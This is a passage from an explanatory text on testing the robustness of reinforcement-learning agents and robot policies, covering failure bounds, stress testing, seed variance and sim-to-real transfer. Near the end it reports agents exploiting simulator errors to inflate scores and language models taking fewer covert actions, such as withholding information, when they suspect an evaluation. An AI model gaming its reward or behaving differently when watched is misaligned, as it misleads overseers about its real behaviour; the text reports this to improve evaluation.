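Two changes can also be acceptable separately but unacceptable together when their effects roughly add. The strongest bounded disturbance gave the Lagrangian TRPO walker a failure rate of 3.1% when applied to the sensors and 3.5% when applied to the motors. Applying it to both gave 6.4%, which is close to what adding the effects would predict but above the 5% limit.

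An average over the grid can hide failures under individual conditions. The walker failed two of the nine conditions in that test, but its nine upper bounds average 3.2%, which GS and colleagues list as a pass in a summary table. Good results in the other seven conditions don't help anyone who uses the robot under the two it failed. Reporting the worst condition beside the average would show these failures.

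The nine conditions also leave gaps. GS and colleagues draw a continuous region where an agent passes and call it the agent's *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which it is fit for use. Their bounds hold only at the grid points. Between those points they interpolate, which is reasonable if performance changes smoothly but has no statistical guarantee.

Ten properties at three levels each give 59,049 combinations, but experimenters don't have to try them all. Fewer than 20 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of levels from different properties at least once, though they may miss a failure that needs three particular levels together. Experimenters can also draw combinations at random. If the agent runs once in each of 59 random combinations without failing, the failure rate over all combinations is at most 5% with 95% confidence, but the agent could still fail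 every time in 2,952 of them.

### Searching for failures

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If an agent fails in one situation out of 10,000, a thousand random runs have only a 9.5% chance of including a failure. A search program uses the results so far to choose the next test. If the agent nearly falls over on a slippery floor while carrying a heavy load, the program tries a slightly more slippery floor or a heavier load.

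*Adaptive stress testing*, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. A second agent controls the disturbances in the simulator. It gains reward when the tested system fails and loses reward for disturbances that would be unlikely in practice. It therefore learns to look for the most probable route to a failure, which is more useful to a developer than one that depends on several rare events happening at once.

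The share of failures in a search is not a failure rate, because the search deliberately spends its time in dangerous situations. It can still yield an estimate if the experimenter knows how likely each situation x was under the search, s(x), and how likely it is ordinarily, q(x). Each failure then receives a weight, and the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ_i F_i q(x_i) / s(x_i),

where F_i is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose a situation that ordinarily occurs once in 10,000 runs makes up a quarter of a 200-run search, and the agent fails in all 50 of those runs. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.25 = 0.0004, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0004 / 200, or one in 10,000.

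Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) use this kind of weighting in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They learn which situations are likely to cause failure from weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often, and then test the final agent mostly in those situations. In simulated driving and the control of a simulated humanoid, this found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The estimate is unbiased only if every situation in which the agent can fail has some chance of being tested. If the final agent has a weakness that the weaker versions lacked, the search may rarely reach it, and the estimate will usually be too low.

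A failure found by a search disproves a claim of robustness if the situation lies within the claimed range and the task is still possible there. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence, because the search may have looked in the wrong places or become stuck near a situation that was difficult but survivable.

A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence if it is guaranteed to cover all the possibilities. The full version of the pick-up room has 1,260 starting layouts, so an experimenter could test them all, running each one repeatedly if the agent chooses its moves at random. For a continuous property such as friction, the experimenter needs a limit on how quickly the score can change as the property changes. If an agent scores 90 at friction values of 0.6 and 0.8, and its score cannot change by more than 200 points per unit of friction, then it must score at least 70 at 0.7. Such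 a limit is rarely available for a neural network controlling a robot, because a tiny difference in friction can determine whether a foot slips.

### Choosing the changes before seeing the results

Researchers who propose a robust training method usually choose the changes on which they test it. If they try ten changes and report only the favourable results, a useless method can look good. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the list of changes, their sizes and the performance measure before the test, and then reporting every result.

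In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) test a method that leaves a trained agent's network unchanged and adds a planning step. This step predicts the results of possible actions and assumes they will turn out slightly worse than expected. For the simulated robot Hopper, they say they avoided cherry-picking by changing the torso's mass and the friction, as an earlier study had done. They also tested pairs of changes together. The method reduced the loss of performance under both single and paired changes.

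Borrowed changes protect against one kind of selection, but researchers can still tune a method until it does well on them. Herremans and colleagues adjusted their settings by hand until robustness stopped improving, and they don't describe a separate set of changes for tuning. If they tuned on the changes in the final test, the improvement may be smaller on other changes. Testing on changes held back until the settings were final would show whether it is.

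### From one agent to its training procedure

All the bounds so far describe a single frozen agent. A different training seed would have produced another agent, which might cope with the change much better or much worse. A claim about the training procedure covers the whole population of agents it could produce.

Let σ_a be the standard deviation of the true average score among those agents, and σ_r the standard deviation from run to run for one agent. If an experimenter trains K agents and tests each in n independent runs, the average over all the runs has variance

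σ_a²/K + σ_r²/(Kn).

More evaluation seeds per agent reduce the error from variation between runs, but only more training seeds can reduce the error from the choice of agent. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 between agents (σ_a) and 20 between runs of the same agent (σ_r). Testing one agent 10,000 times then estimates the training procedure's average with a standard error of 10.0, nearly all of it due to the choice of agent. Testing five agents 20 times each gives a standard error of 4.9 with a hundredth of the runs.

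The two studies above roughly follow these designs. GS and colleagues tested one agent per algorithm and task, all from training seed 0, in 10,000 episodes per condition. This suits their purpose, because a buyer wants to know about the agent on offer. Herremans and colleagues wanted to know whether a method works, and they used five training seeds with 20 episodes each.

The zero-failure formula also applies to agents. If one agent passes a test, up to 95% of the agents from the same training procedure could still fail it, at 95% confidence. The figure falls to 45% if five out of five agents pass, and to 26% if ten out of ten pass. To show that at most 5% would fail, an experimenter would have to train 59 agents and see all of them pass. Experimenters can seldom train that many, so most claims about training procedures are based on averages over a few agents.

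### Do agents from the same procedure act alike?

Agents trained with different seeds may have similar scores in the ordinary game and still behave differently when something changes. In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) measure this by putting several agents trained with the same procedure into the same changed state and comparing their next actions.

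Their measure uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD), which is zero when several probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

JSD = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution).

H is the entropy, −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), which measures in bits how spread out the probabilities P(a) of the actions are. With N agents the divergence can be at most log₂ N, so the measure

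R = 1 − JSD / log₂ N

lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means complete agreement.

A greedy agent always chooses the action it rates highest, so its own entropy is zero and the divergence depends only on how the agents divide among the actions. If ten greedy agents split evenly between two actions, the divergence is one bit, log₂ 10 is 3.32, and R = 1 − 1/3.32 = 0.70, so a score of 0.70 need not mean broad agreement. If nine agree and one differs, R is 0.86. With six actions available, R is lowest when two agents choose each of four actions and one agent chooses each of the other two. The divergence is then 2.52 bits and R is 0.24.

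Avery and colleagues applied the measure to eight algorithms in Toybox's rebuilt versions of Space Invaders, Amidar and Breakout. For each algorithm and game, they trained 11 agents. One played the game to supply 30 states, and the researchers compared the other ten. They changed each state in dozens of ways (88 in Space Invaders), for example by removing an enemy or shifting the shields that protect the player. The table shows four of the algorithms in Space Invaders after 10 million frames of training.

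| Algorithm | Score in the ordinary game | R in ordinary states | R in changed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQN | Low | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Rainbow | High | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| DQN | High | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| PPO | Low | 0.42 | 0.32 |

High performance did not imply high R. The DQN agents played well but often chose different actions, while the VQN agents played badly but chose mostly similar actions.

DQN's agreement was almost perfect at the start, with an R of 1.00 in both ordinary and changed states after 50,000 frames. Avery and colleagues examined such cases and found that the agents were repeating a single default action because they had learned little else. As the agents improved at the game, they began to choose different actions, and R fell.

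The values for PPO and A2C are harder to interpret, because these agents choose their actions partly at random. Avery and colleagues draw one action from each agent, calculate R, and average over 30 repetitions. With this method, ten identical copies of an agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability would score only about 0.72. Ten agents choosing at random among the six actions of Space Invaders would average about 0.35. PPO and A2C both scored about 0.35 after 50,000 frames, as one would expect of agents that had barely begun to learn. A low value for these algorithms may therefore reflect randomness within each agent as well as differences between agents.

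The measure that Avery and colleagues call *interventional robustness*, R, compares agents' single actions, not how well they keep performing under a change. Ten agents that all walk into the same wall have an R of 1, while ten that pass an obstacle safely, five on each side, have an R of 0.70. Because R leaves out what happens after each action, it cannot show whether a difference between two actions mattered. In Amidar, DQN's agents agreed more in changed states than in ordinary ones, with an R of 0.58 against 0.33, but this alone does not show whether they played well in the changed states.

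Agreement is still useful to measure. For example, if a company retrains its agent every month, each new agent is another draw from the same training procedure. If R is low, the new agent may react differently from the old one in an unusual situation, and an explanation of the old agent's behaviour may no longer apply.

### Comparing algorithms with one agent each

The comparison between A2C and PPO under attack used one pretrained agent per algorithm in each game. The ten seeds were evaluation seeds, so they show how much each agent's results vary from run to run, not how much agents trained with the same algorithm differ. Fujimoto and colleagues limit one of their conclusions to the pretrained agents, but elsewhere they write that A2C agents tend to be more robust than PPO agents, and in their protocol they refer to one algorithm performing better than another.

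Testing only one agent per algorithm can easily mislead. Suppose an attack lowers the scores of agents trained with either of two algorithms by 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across training seeds. The difference in score drop between one agent from each algorithm then has a standard deviation of about 21 points, so the two drops will differ by 20 points or more about a third of the time, although neither algorithm is more robust to the attack. With enough evaluation seeds, the confidence interval around the difference between these two agents becomes very narrow, and the experimenter may mistake it for a precise comparison of the algorithms.

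Testing nine games helps somewhat, because each game has its own pair of trained agents. If A2C and PPO were equally robust, A2C would be unlikely to lose less in every game. Such a result would therefore be some evidence about the algorithms in general, even though one pair of agents cannot settle the question for a single game such as Qbert or Pong. The published pattern is less consistent, and PPO's higher ordinary scores could also explain it.

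To compare the algorithms themselves, an experimenter would train several agents with each, test every agent with and without the attack, and calculate one loss per agent. The experimenter would then compare the two groups of losses, with the number of agents as the sample size. In the example with a standard deviation of 15 points, using ten agents per algorithm would reduce the standard error of the difference from 21 points to about 7.

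## Does a result in the simulator hold in the real system?

Testing more agents and more changes makes a result more general, but all the runs still take place in a simulator. Suppose a simulated robot falls over when an experimenter makes the floor more slippery. A control run can show that the lower friction caused the fall in this simulator. It follows that a real robot would fall on an equally slippery floor only if friction acts in the simulator as it does in the world. A simulator can get the effect of lower friction wrong even if it reproduces ordinary conditions perfectly.

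### Two simulators that agree until the friction changes

For example, a robot might push a block across a table and release it at 2 metres per second. The block then slows by 4 metres per second every second. In one simulator, friction with the table causes all of this slowing. In a second, friction causes three quarters of it and a cable trailing behind the block causes the rest.

A block that starts at speed v and slows at a constant rate a slides v²/(2a), which is 0.5 metres in both simulators. The simulators also agree at every other starting speed, so we cannot tell from recordings of ordinary pushes which one is right. The experimenter then halves the friction.

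| | Slowing from friction | Slowing from the cable | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 2 | 0 | 4 / (2 × 2) = 1.0 m |
| Second simulator | 1.5 | 1 | 4 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.8 m |

If the table ends 90 centimetres from the point of release, the block falls off in the first simulator and stays on in the second. Each result is correct for its own simulator. To learn which one holds for the real table, somebody has to make that table more slippery or remove the cable, then push the block again.

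### Which mechanisms have to be the same?

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) explain in *External Validity* when an experimental result from one population carries over to another, a property they call *transportability*. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. The same reasoning applies with the simulator in place of Los Angeles and the real robot in place of New York.

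The method starts from a causal diagram that both places share. The researcher adds a marker to every variable whose mechanism, or whose random noise, might differ between the two. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both. Let X be the friction, Y the outcome, and let an asterisk denote the real system. The effect carries over unchanged,

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)),

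if the marked differences can affect the outcome only through the value that X would ordinarily have. A simulator may therefore be wrong about how often floors are slippery, because the intervention overrides that anyway. It may not be wrong about how a foot moves on a slippery floor.

Some differences can be corrected. Suppose the robot carries loads of different weights, Z, and the simulator is right about each weight but has the wrong mixture of them. The experimenter can then reweight the results:

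P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

If the robot succeeds on a slippery floor in 90% of runs with a light load and 40% with a heavy one, its overall success rate is 65% when half the runs use each load. In a warehouse where 80% of the loads are heavy, the rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%.

The correction is different if Z lies between the change and the outcome. Let Z now be whether the robot's foot slips, and suppose the simulator is wrong about how often this happens but right about what follows. Then

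P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)).

Suppose a simulated robot succeeds in 90% of runs without a slip and 20% of runs with one. If 10% of simulated runs include a slip, the overall success rate in the simulator is 83%. If the robot slips in 40% of real runs measured on a slippery floor, the corrected rate is 62%. The experimenter needs real data on how often the robot slips, but not on every possible outcome of a run.

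*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) extends this to arbitrary diagrams. In practice, it is hard to know where to put the markers. Of the four equations for an agent and its environment, a frozen agent's memory and action functions are the same program in the simulator and the real system, but the equations for the world and the observations may differ. Marking these two as a whole would prevent any transfer, so the experimenter has to split them into parts, such as friction, weight, motor delay and camera position, and judge each separately. Pearl and Bareinboim assume the experimenter already knows which parts differ. Researchers can test that assumption by running the same agents in both systems.

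### Nine navigation agents in a real room

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran such a test. They used reinforcement learning to train nine agents in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, with different sensors and training settings. Each agent had to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point among cardboard obstacles and stop within 20 centimetres of it. The researchers made a simulated copy of the real room from a 3D scan, then ran identical code in both. Every agent made five trips in each of three layouts, three times over, for 405 real and 405 simulated runs. The real runs took about 40 hours, whereas a simulated evaluation took less than a minute.

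Nearly all of the nine agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between the two rates was 0.18. A second measure, which also rewards short routes, had a correlation of 0.60 between simulation and reality, and the simulator put nine of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

Kadian and colleagues found that the simulator's main fault was in how it handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped. They tried the simulator with and without sliding, each at 11 levels of random motor error. The best setting, with no sliding and no motor error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route measure, though five pairs were still in the wrong order.

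These improved figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the same agents and the same room. Removing sliding is independently justified because the real robot doesn't slide, but removing motor error isn't, because real robots have it. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error was inaccurate. A setting can therefore improve the match between scores without making the simulator more realistic.

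### Ranking, success rate and size of the drop

A developer choosing between two agents needs the simulator to rank them correctly. Someone deciding whether a robot is good enough to use needs it to predict the robot's actual success rate, and someone testing robustness needs it to predict how much performance drops when conditions change. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) similarly distinguishes between how well an evaluator preserves the ranking, the predicted success and the risk profile of a set of policies.

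Most of the newer studies concern robot-arm policies trained by *imitation*, which means copying recorded demonstrations instead of maximising a reward. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of simulated tasks called SIMPLER for policies trained on real recordings. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied the real textures, and adjusted the simulated joints until the arm moved like the real one.

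To judge rankings, they introduced the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). If the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between their real success rates. The MMRV is the average of each policy's largest penalty, so reversing two nearly equal policies adds little to it. The ordinary correlation coefficient lacks this property and, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also notes, can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates.

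Another version of SIMPLER, which averages over randomly varied scenes instead of copying the real one, shows how the penalty works. These are three of its six results for opening and closing drawers.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 87.0% | 32.3% | 0.389 |
| RT-1, after 15% of its training | 79.6% | 26.7% | 0.315 |
| RT-2-X | 48.1% | 35.3% | 0.389 |

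The simulator ranks the worst of the three policies first, so their MMRV is 0.364. It also underestimates the fully trained policy by almost 55 percentage points. The version with copied scenes did much better. Its MMRV for all six policies averaged 0.056 over three tasks, with an average correlation of 0.924.

Li and colleagues also measured drops in success directly, which is rarer and more relevant to robustness. They changed the background, lighting, table surface, camera position and number of distracting objects for two versions of RT-1, both in simulation and on the real robot. New plain table colours lowered real success by 4% on average and simulated success by 2%. New patterned surfaces lowered them by 25% and 24% respectively.

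The simulator also predicted a weakness that nobody had looked for on the real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour and texture of the robot's arm, while another policy, RT-1-X, was much less sensitive. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

All these changes affect what the policy sees. Li and colleagues also varied friction and mass, but only in simulation, to test whether plausible errors in these values would change the ranking of policies. The ranking did not change, although success rates moved by up to 15%. This is useful to someone comparing policies, but it does not show whether a real robot would respond to lower friction as the simulated one did.

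### Later comparisons with real robots

*GSWorld* (2025) compared two policies, ACT and π0, that had trained only on real data.

| Task | ACT, real | ACT, simulated | π0, real | π0, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a box | 50% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Pour sauce | 40% | 28% | 60% | 40% |
| Stack cans | 50% | 42% | 40% | 32% |
| Arrange cans | 60% | 48% | 60% | 50% |

The better policy also scores higher in the simulator in all three tasks where the real success rates differ, but the simulated rates are 6 to 20 points too low. A constant error would cancel out when we subtract one condition's success rate from another's, but this error varies. On the real robot, π0 is equally good at placing a box and pouring sauce, while in the simulator it is 12 points worse at pouring. If these were two conditions in a robustness test, we would measure a drop in the simulator that is absent from the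 real results.

*DREAM* (2026) found a similar pattern in scenes reconstructed from a real workspace. The simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but nearly all its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. With only three policies, unrelated, normally distributed scores would reach a correlation of 0.98 about 6% of the time, and a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

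Larger comparisons exist for some tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and those of 752 real trials of picking up objects, but it has fewer real trials of opening and closing things, and their error bars are wider. A small number of real runs often limits what a comparison can show. *PolaRiS* (2025) ran each policy 20 times in each of six real environments, and a success rate of 50% measured in 20 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

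Agreement also varies with the task. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 on general manipulation and 0.74 over all tasks. On one task the policy succeeded in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but in different ways, which success rates alone don't show. Soft objects are particularly hard to simulate. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) measured a correlation of only 0.24 between a standard simulator and reality on a rope-routing task. In the paper's own simulator, built for soft objects, success rose and fell with real success during training, even in some cases where the simulated rates were wrong.

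The high correlations for imitation policies may not apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning. A policy that learned from real recordings has never encountered the simulator's errors before the test. A reinforcement-learning agent has often been trained entirely in the simulator used to test it, and it learns to exploit any error that raises its reward. Kadian and colleagues' first result, a correlation of 0.18, came from agents trained this way.

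### Simulators learned from video

Some researchers replace the physics program with a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the next camera image after each action. The policy acts on the predicted images, and a person or a second model judges whether it succeeded. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that such a model preserved the ranking of policies and imitated the arm's movements well, but was less accurate at predicting how objects respond to touch. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the rankings are useful, although the predicted success rates do not always match the real ones.

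The typical error is to make tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports this for both of the models it tested, and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found scores slightly above the real ones. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces the problem to failed grasps, after which the model may show the object in the gripper anyway. Its comparison used a physics simulator, not a real robot, as the standard of truth. With x for the true success rate and y for the predicted one, the baseline model followed the line

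y = 0.919x + 0.087.

This line preserves every ranking but distorts the size of drops. If a change lowers true success from 90% to 10%, the model predicts a fall from 91% to 18%, which underestimates the damage. Nearly all the error is in the second figure, because the model errs mainly on failures. Additional training reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

*DreamTrue* gave its models the actions in advance, and so did *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), whose model predicted what would happen from the first image and the policy's sequence of actions. Across six policies with 90 sessions each, it found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success, one of the closest reported matches with real robots. Predicting from known actions is easier than serving as the policy's environment, where a wrong image can lead to a wrong action and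 then to a worse image. *PlayWorld* (2026), which let policies respond to the predicted images, found a correlation of 0.88.

A learned model has a further weakness in a robustness test. The experimenter can alter the first image, but the model usually has no friction parameter to change. If the recordings show only ordinary friction, the model contains no more information about a slippery table than the two simulators of the sliding block did.

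### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Real trials can correct a simulator's bias without replacing it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use *prediction-powered inference*, which combines many cheap predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. The experimenter draws situations at random, runs the policy in simulation in all of them, and repeats n of them on the real robot. Let Y_i be the real score in situation i and f_i the simulated one. With N further simulated runs, one version of the estimate is

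(1/n) Σ_paired (Y_i − f_i) + (1/N) Σ_further f_i.

The first term is the simulator's average error, and the second is its average score. Any bias in the simulator is subtracted in the first term and added in the second, so it cancels on average.

Suppose, for example, that 50 paired trials come out like this.

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 29 | 2 |
| Real failure | 7 | 12 |

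The success rate is 62% in the 50 real trials and 72% in simulation, so the simulator overestimates success by 10 points. If the success rate in 1,000 further simulated runs is 78%, the corrected estimate is 68%. Its standard error is about 6.0 points, compared with 6.9 for the real trials alone. Reaching 6.0 points without the simulator would take about 66 real trials, 16 more than were run.

This is a modest saving for 1,050 simulated runs, because the first term is still estimated from 50 trials. That term's precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes, just as the gain from shared seeds depends on the correlation between paired runs. Let σ_Y and σ_f be the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ their correlation. The error Y − f varies less than the real scores only if ρ is greater than σ_f/(2σ_Y). If the two standard deviations are equal,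 ρ must exceed 0.5, and in the example it is 0.61. Here ρ is measured across individual situations for one policy, and such correlations tend to be much lower than those measured across the average scores of several policies.

Badithela and colleagues tested two imitation policies that picked up and placed objects, with 60 paired evaluations each. For the first, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For the second, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position for the second policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. Most of the additional simulated runs used objects from a different collection than the real ones, so the estimates also depend on the assumption that the two collections are equally difficult.

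A related method, *control variates*, gives the simulator less weight when it predicts poorly. It subtracts the simulated average in the paired runs from the simulated average in the further runs, multiplies the difference by λ, and adds the result to the real average. The best λ is ρσ_Y/σ_f, which is 0.66 in the example. The estimate becomes 62 + 0.66 × (78 − 72) = 66%, with a standard error of about 5.5 points. However, the experimenter has to estimate both λ and the variance from the same few real trials. In Badithela and colleagues' tests, the confidence intervals from one such method could contain the true value less often than they should.

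Both corrections hold only for the conditions tested in the real trials. In the example of the sliding block, both simulators are exactly right on the ordinary table, so ordinary trials would give a correction of zero. To correct a drop in performance, the experimenter also has to run some real trials with the change. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to choose such trials, with a budget of 100 trials and variations in camera viewpoint, table height and object position.

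### Agents that exploit the simulator's errors

The robots that slid along walls in Habitat could cut corners, because the simulator measured their route as a straight line even where that line passed through the wall. Kadian and colleagues call this cheating. Turning sliding off is an intervention on frozen agents, and in a large set of scanned buildings it lowered the average route score by 0.27 for the three agents trained with sliding and by 0.17 for the six trained without it. So part of the gain from sliding went to any agent that touched a wall, and only the rest could come from agents having learned to exploit it. Even that is uncertain, because the three agents had also trained without motor error.

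An exploit can make an agent look robust. If an experimenter adds obstacles to the room, a sliding agent may lose few points in the simulator, while the real robot stops at the first contact. This can happen even if simulated and real scores matched well for earlier agents. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a modelling error. An experimenter can look for exploits by changing the rules the simulator is most likely to get wrong, such as those for collisions, and checking whether the agent's score changes.

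An agent may also behave differently in a simulator because it recognises a test. The evidence for this comes from language models trained with reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. The more aware the models were of this, the fewer covert actions they took, such as withholding relevant information. Good behaviour in a simulated office is therefore weaker evidence of how such a model would behave in a real one. A small network that steers a robot may also act differently in simulation and in reality, but an unfamiliar camera image is enough to explain that.

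### What a flawed simulator can still do

Simulated tests are relevant to the real system because a developer who claims that an agent is robust usually relies on simulated runs too. A failure in the same simulator, within the claimed range of changes, refutes that claim as it stands. The developer can reply that the simulator is wrong about this change, but then the agent's earlier successes under the same change no longer support the claim either.

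Simulated failures also help researchers choose which real trials to run. Li and colleagues, for example, would have had little reason to wrap a robot's arm in gift paper without the simulated result. Some trials are too dangerous to run in the real world. In the same study, the operators stopped the real drawer tests of a barely trained policy after two attempts because it might have damaged the robot. The policy could keep failing in simulation without that risk.

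A failure in simulation is an artefact if it comes from something in the simulator that the real system lacks. When Li and colleagues first replayed the actions of a successful real grasp, the simulated gripper missed the can, because the real controller's settings did not produce the same movements in the simulator. Any policy tested with those settings would have appeared to control the gripper poorly. Replaying recorded actions is a good check for such artefacts because it does not involve the policy and the correct outcome is known. Settings that reproduced the real movements more closely also gave more accurate rankings of policies. For picking up the can, the MMRV was 0.031 with the best-fitting settings and 0.070 and 0.100 with two worse ones.

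Other checks vary the parts of the simulator that the experimenter is unsure of. If the agent fails at a friction of 0.30 but not at 0.29 or 0.31, or fails in one physics engine but not in another, the simulator is a likely cause. A failure that persists across all plausible settings is a better candidate for a trial in the real system.

A simulated failure can be a poor estimate of real performance and still reveal something about the policy. Octo-Base never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but it succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one of the corrected versions, the same rate as in the real robot's trials. The zero success rate was therefore badly wrong as an estimate of ordinary performance, but it was also the first sign that the policy depended on the arm's colour.
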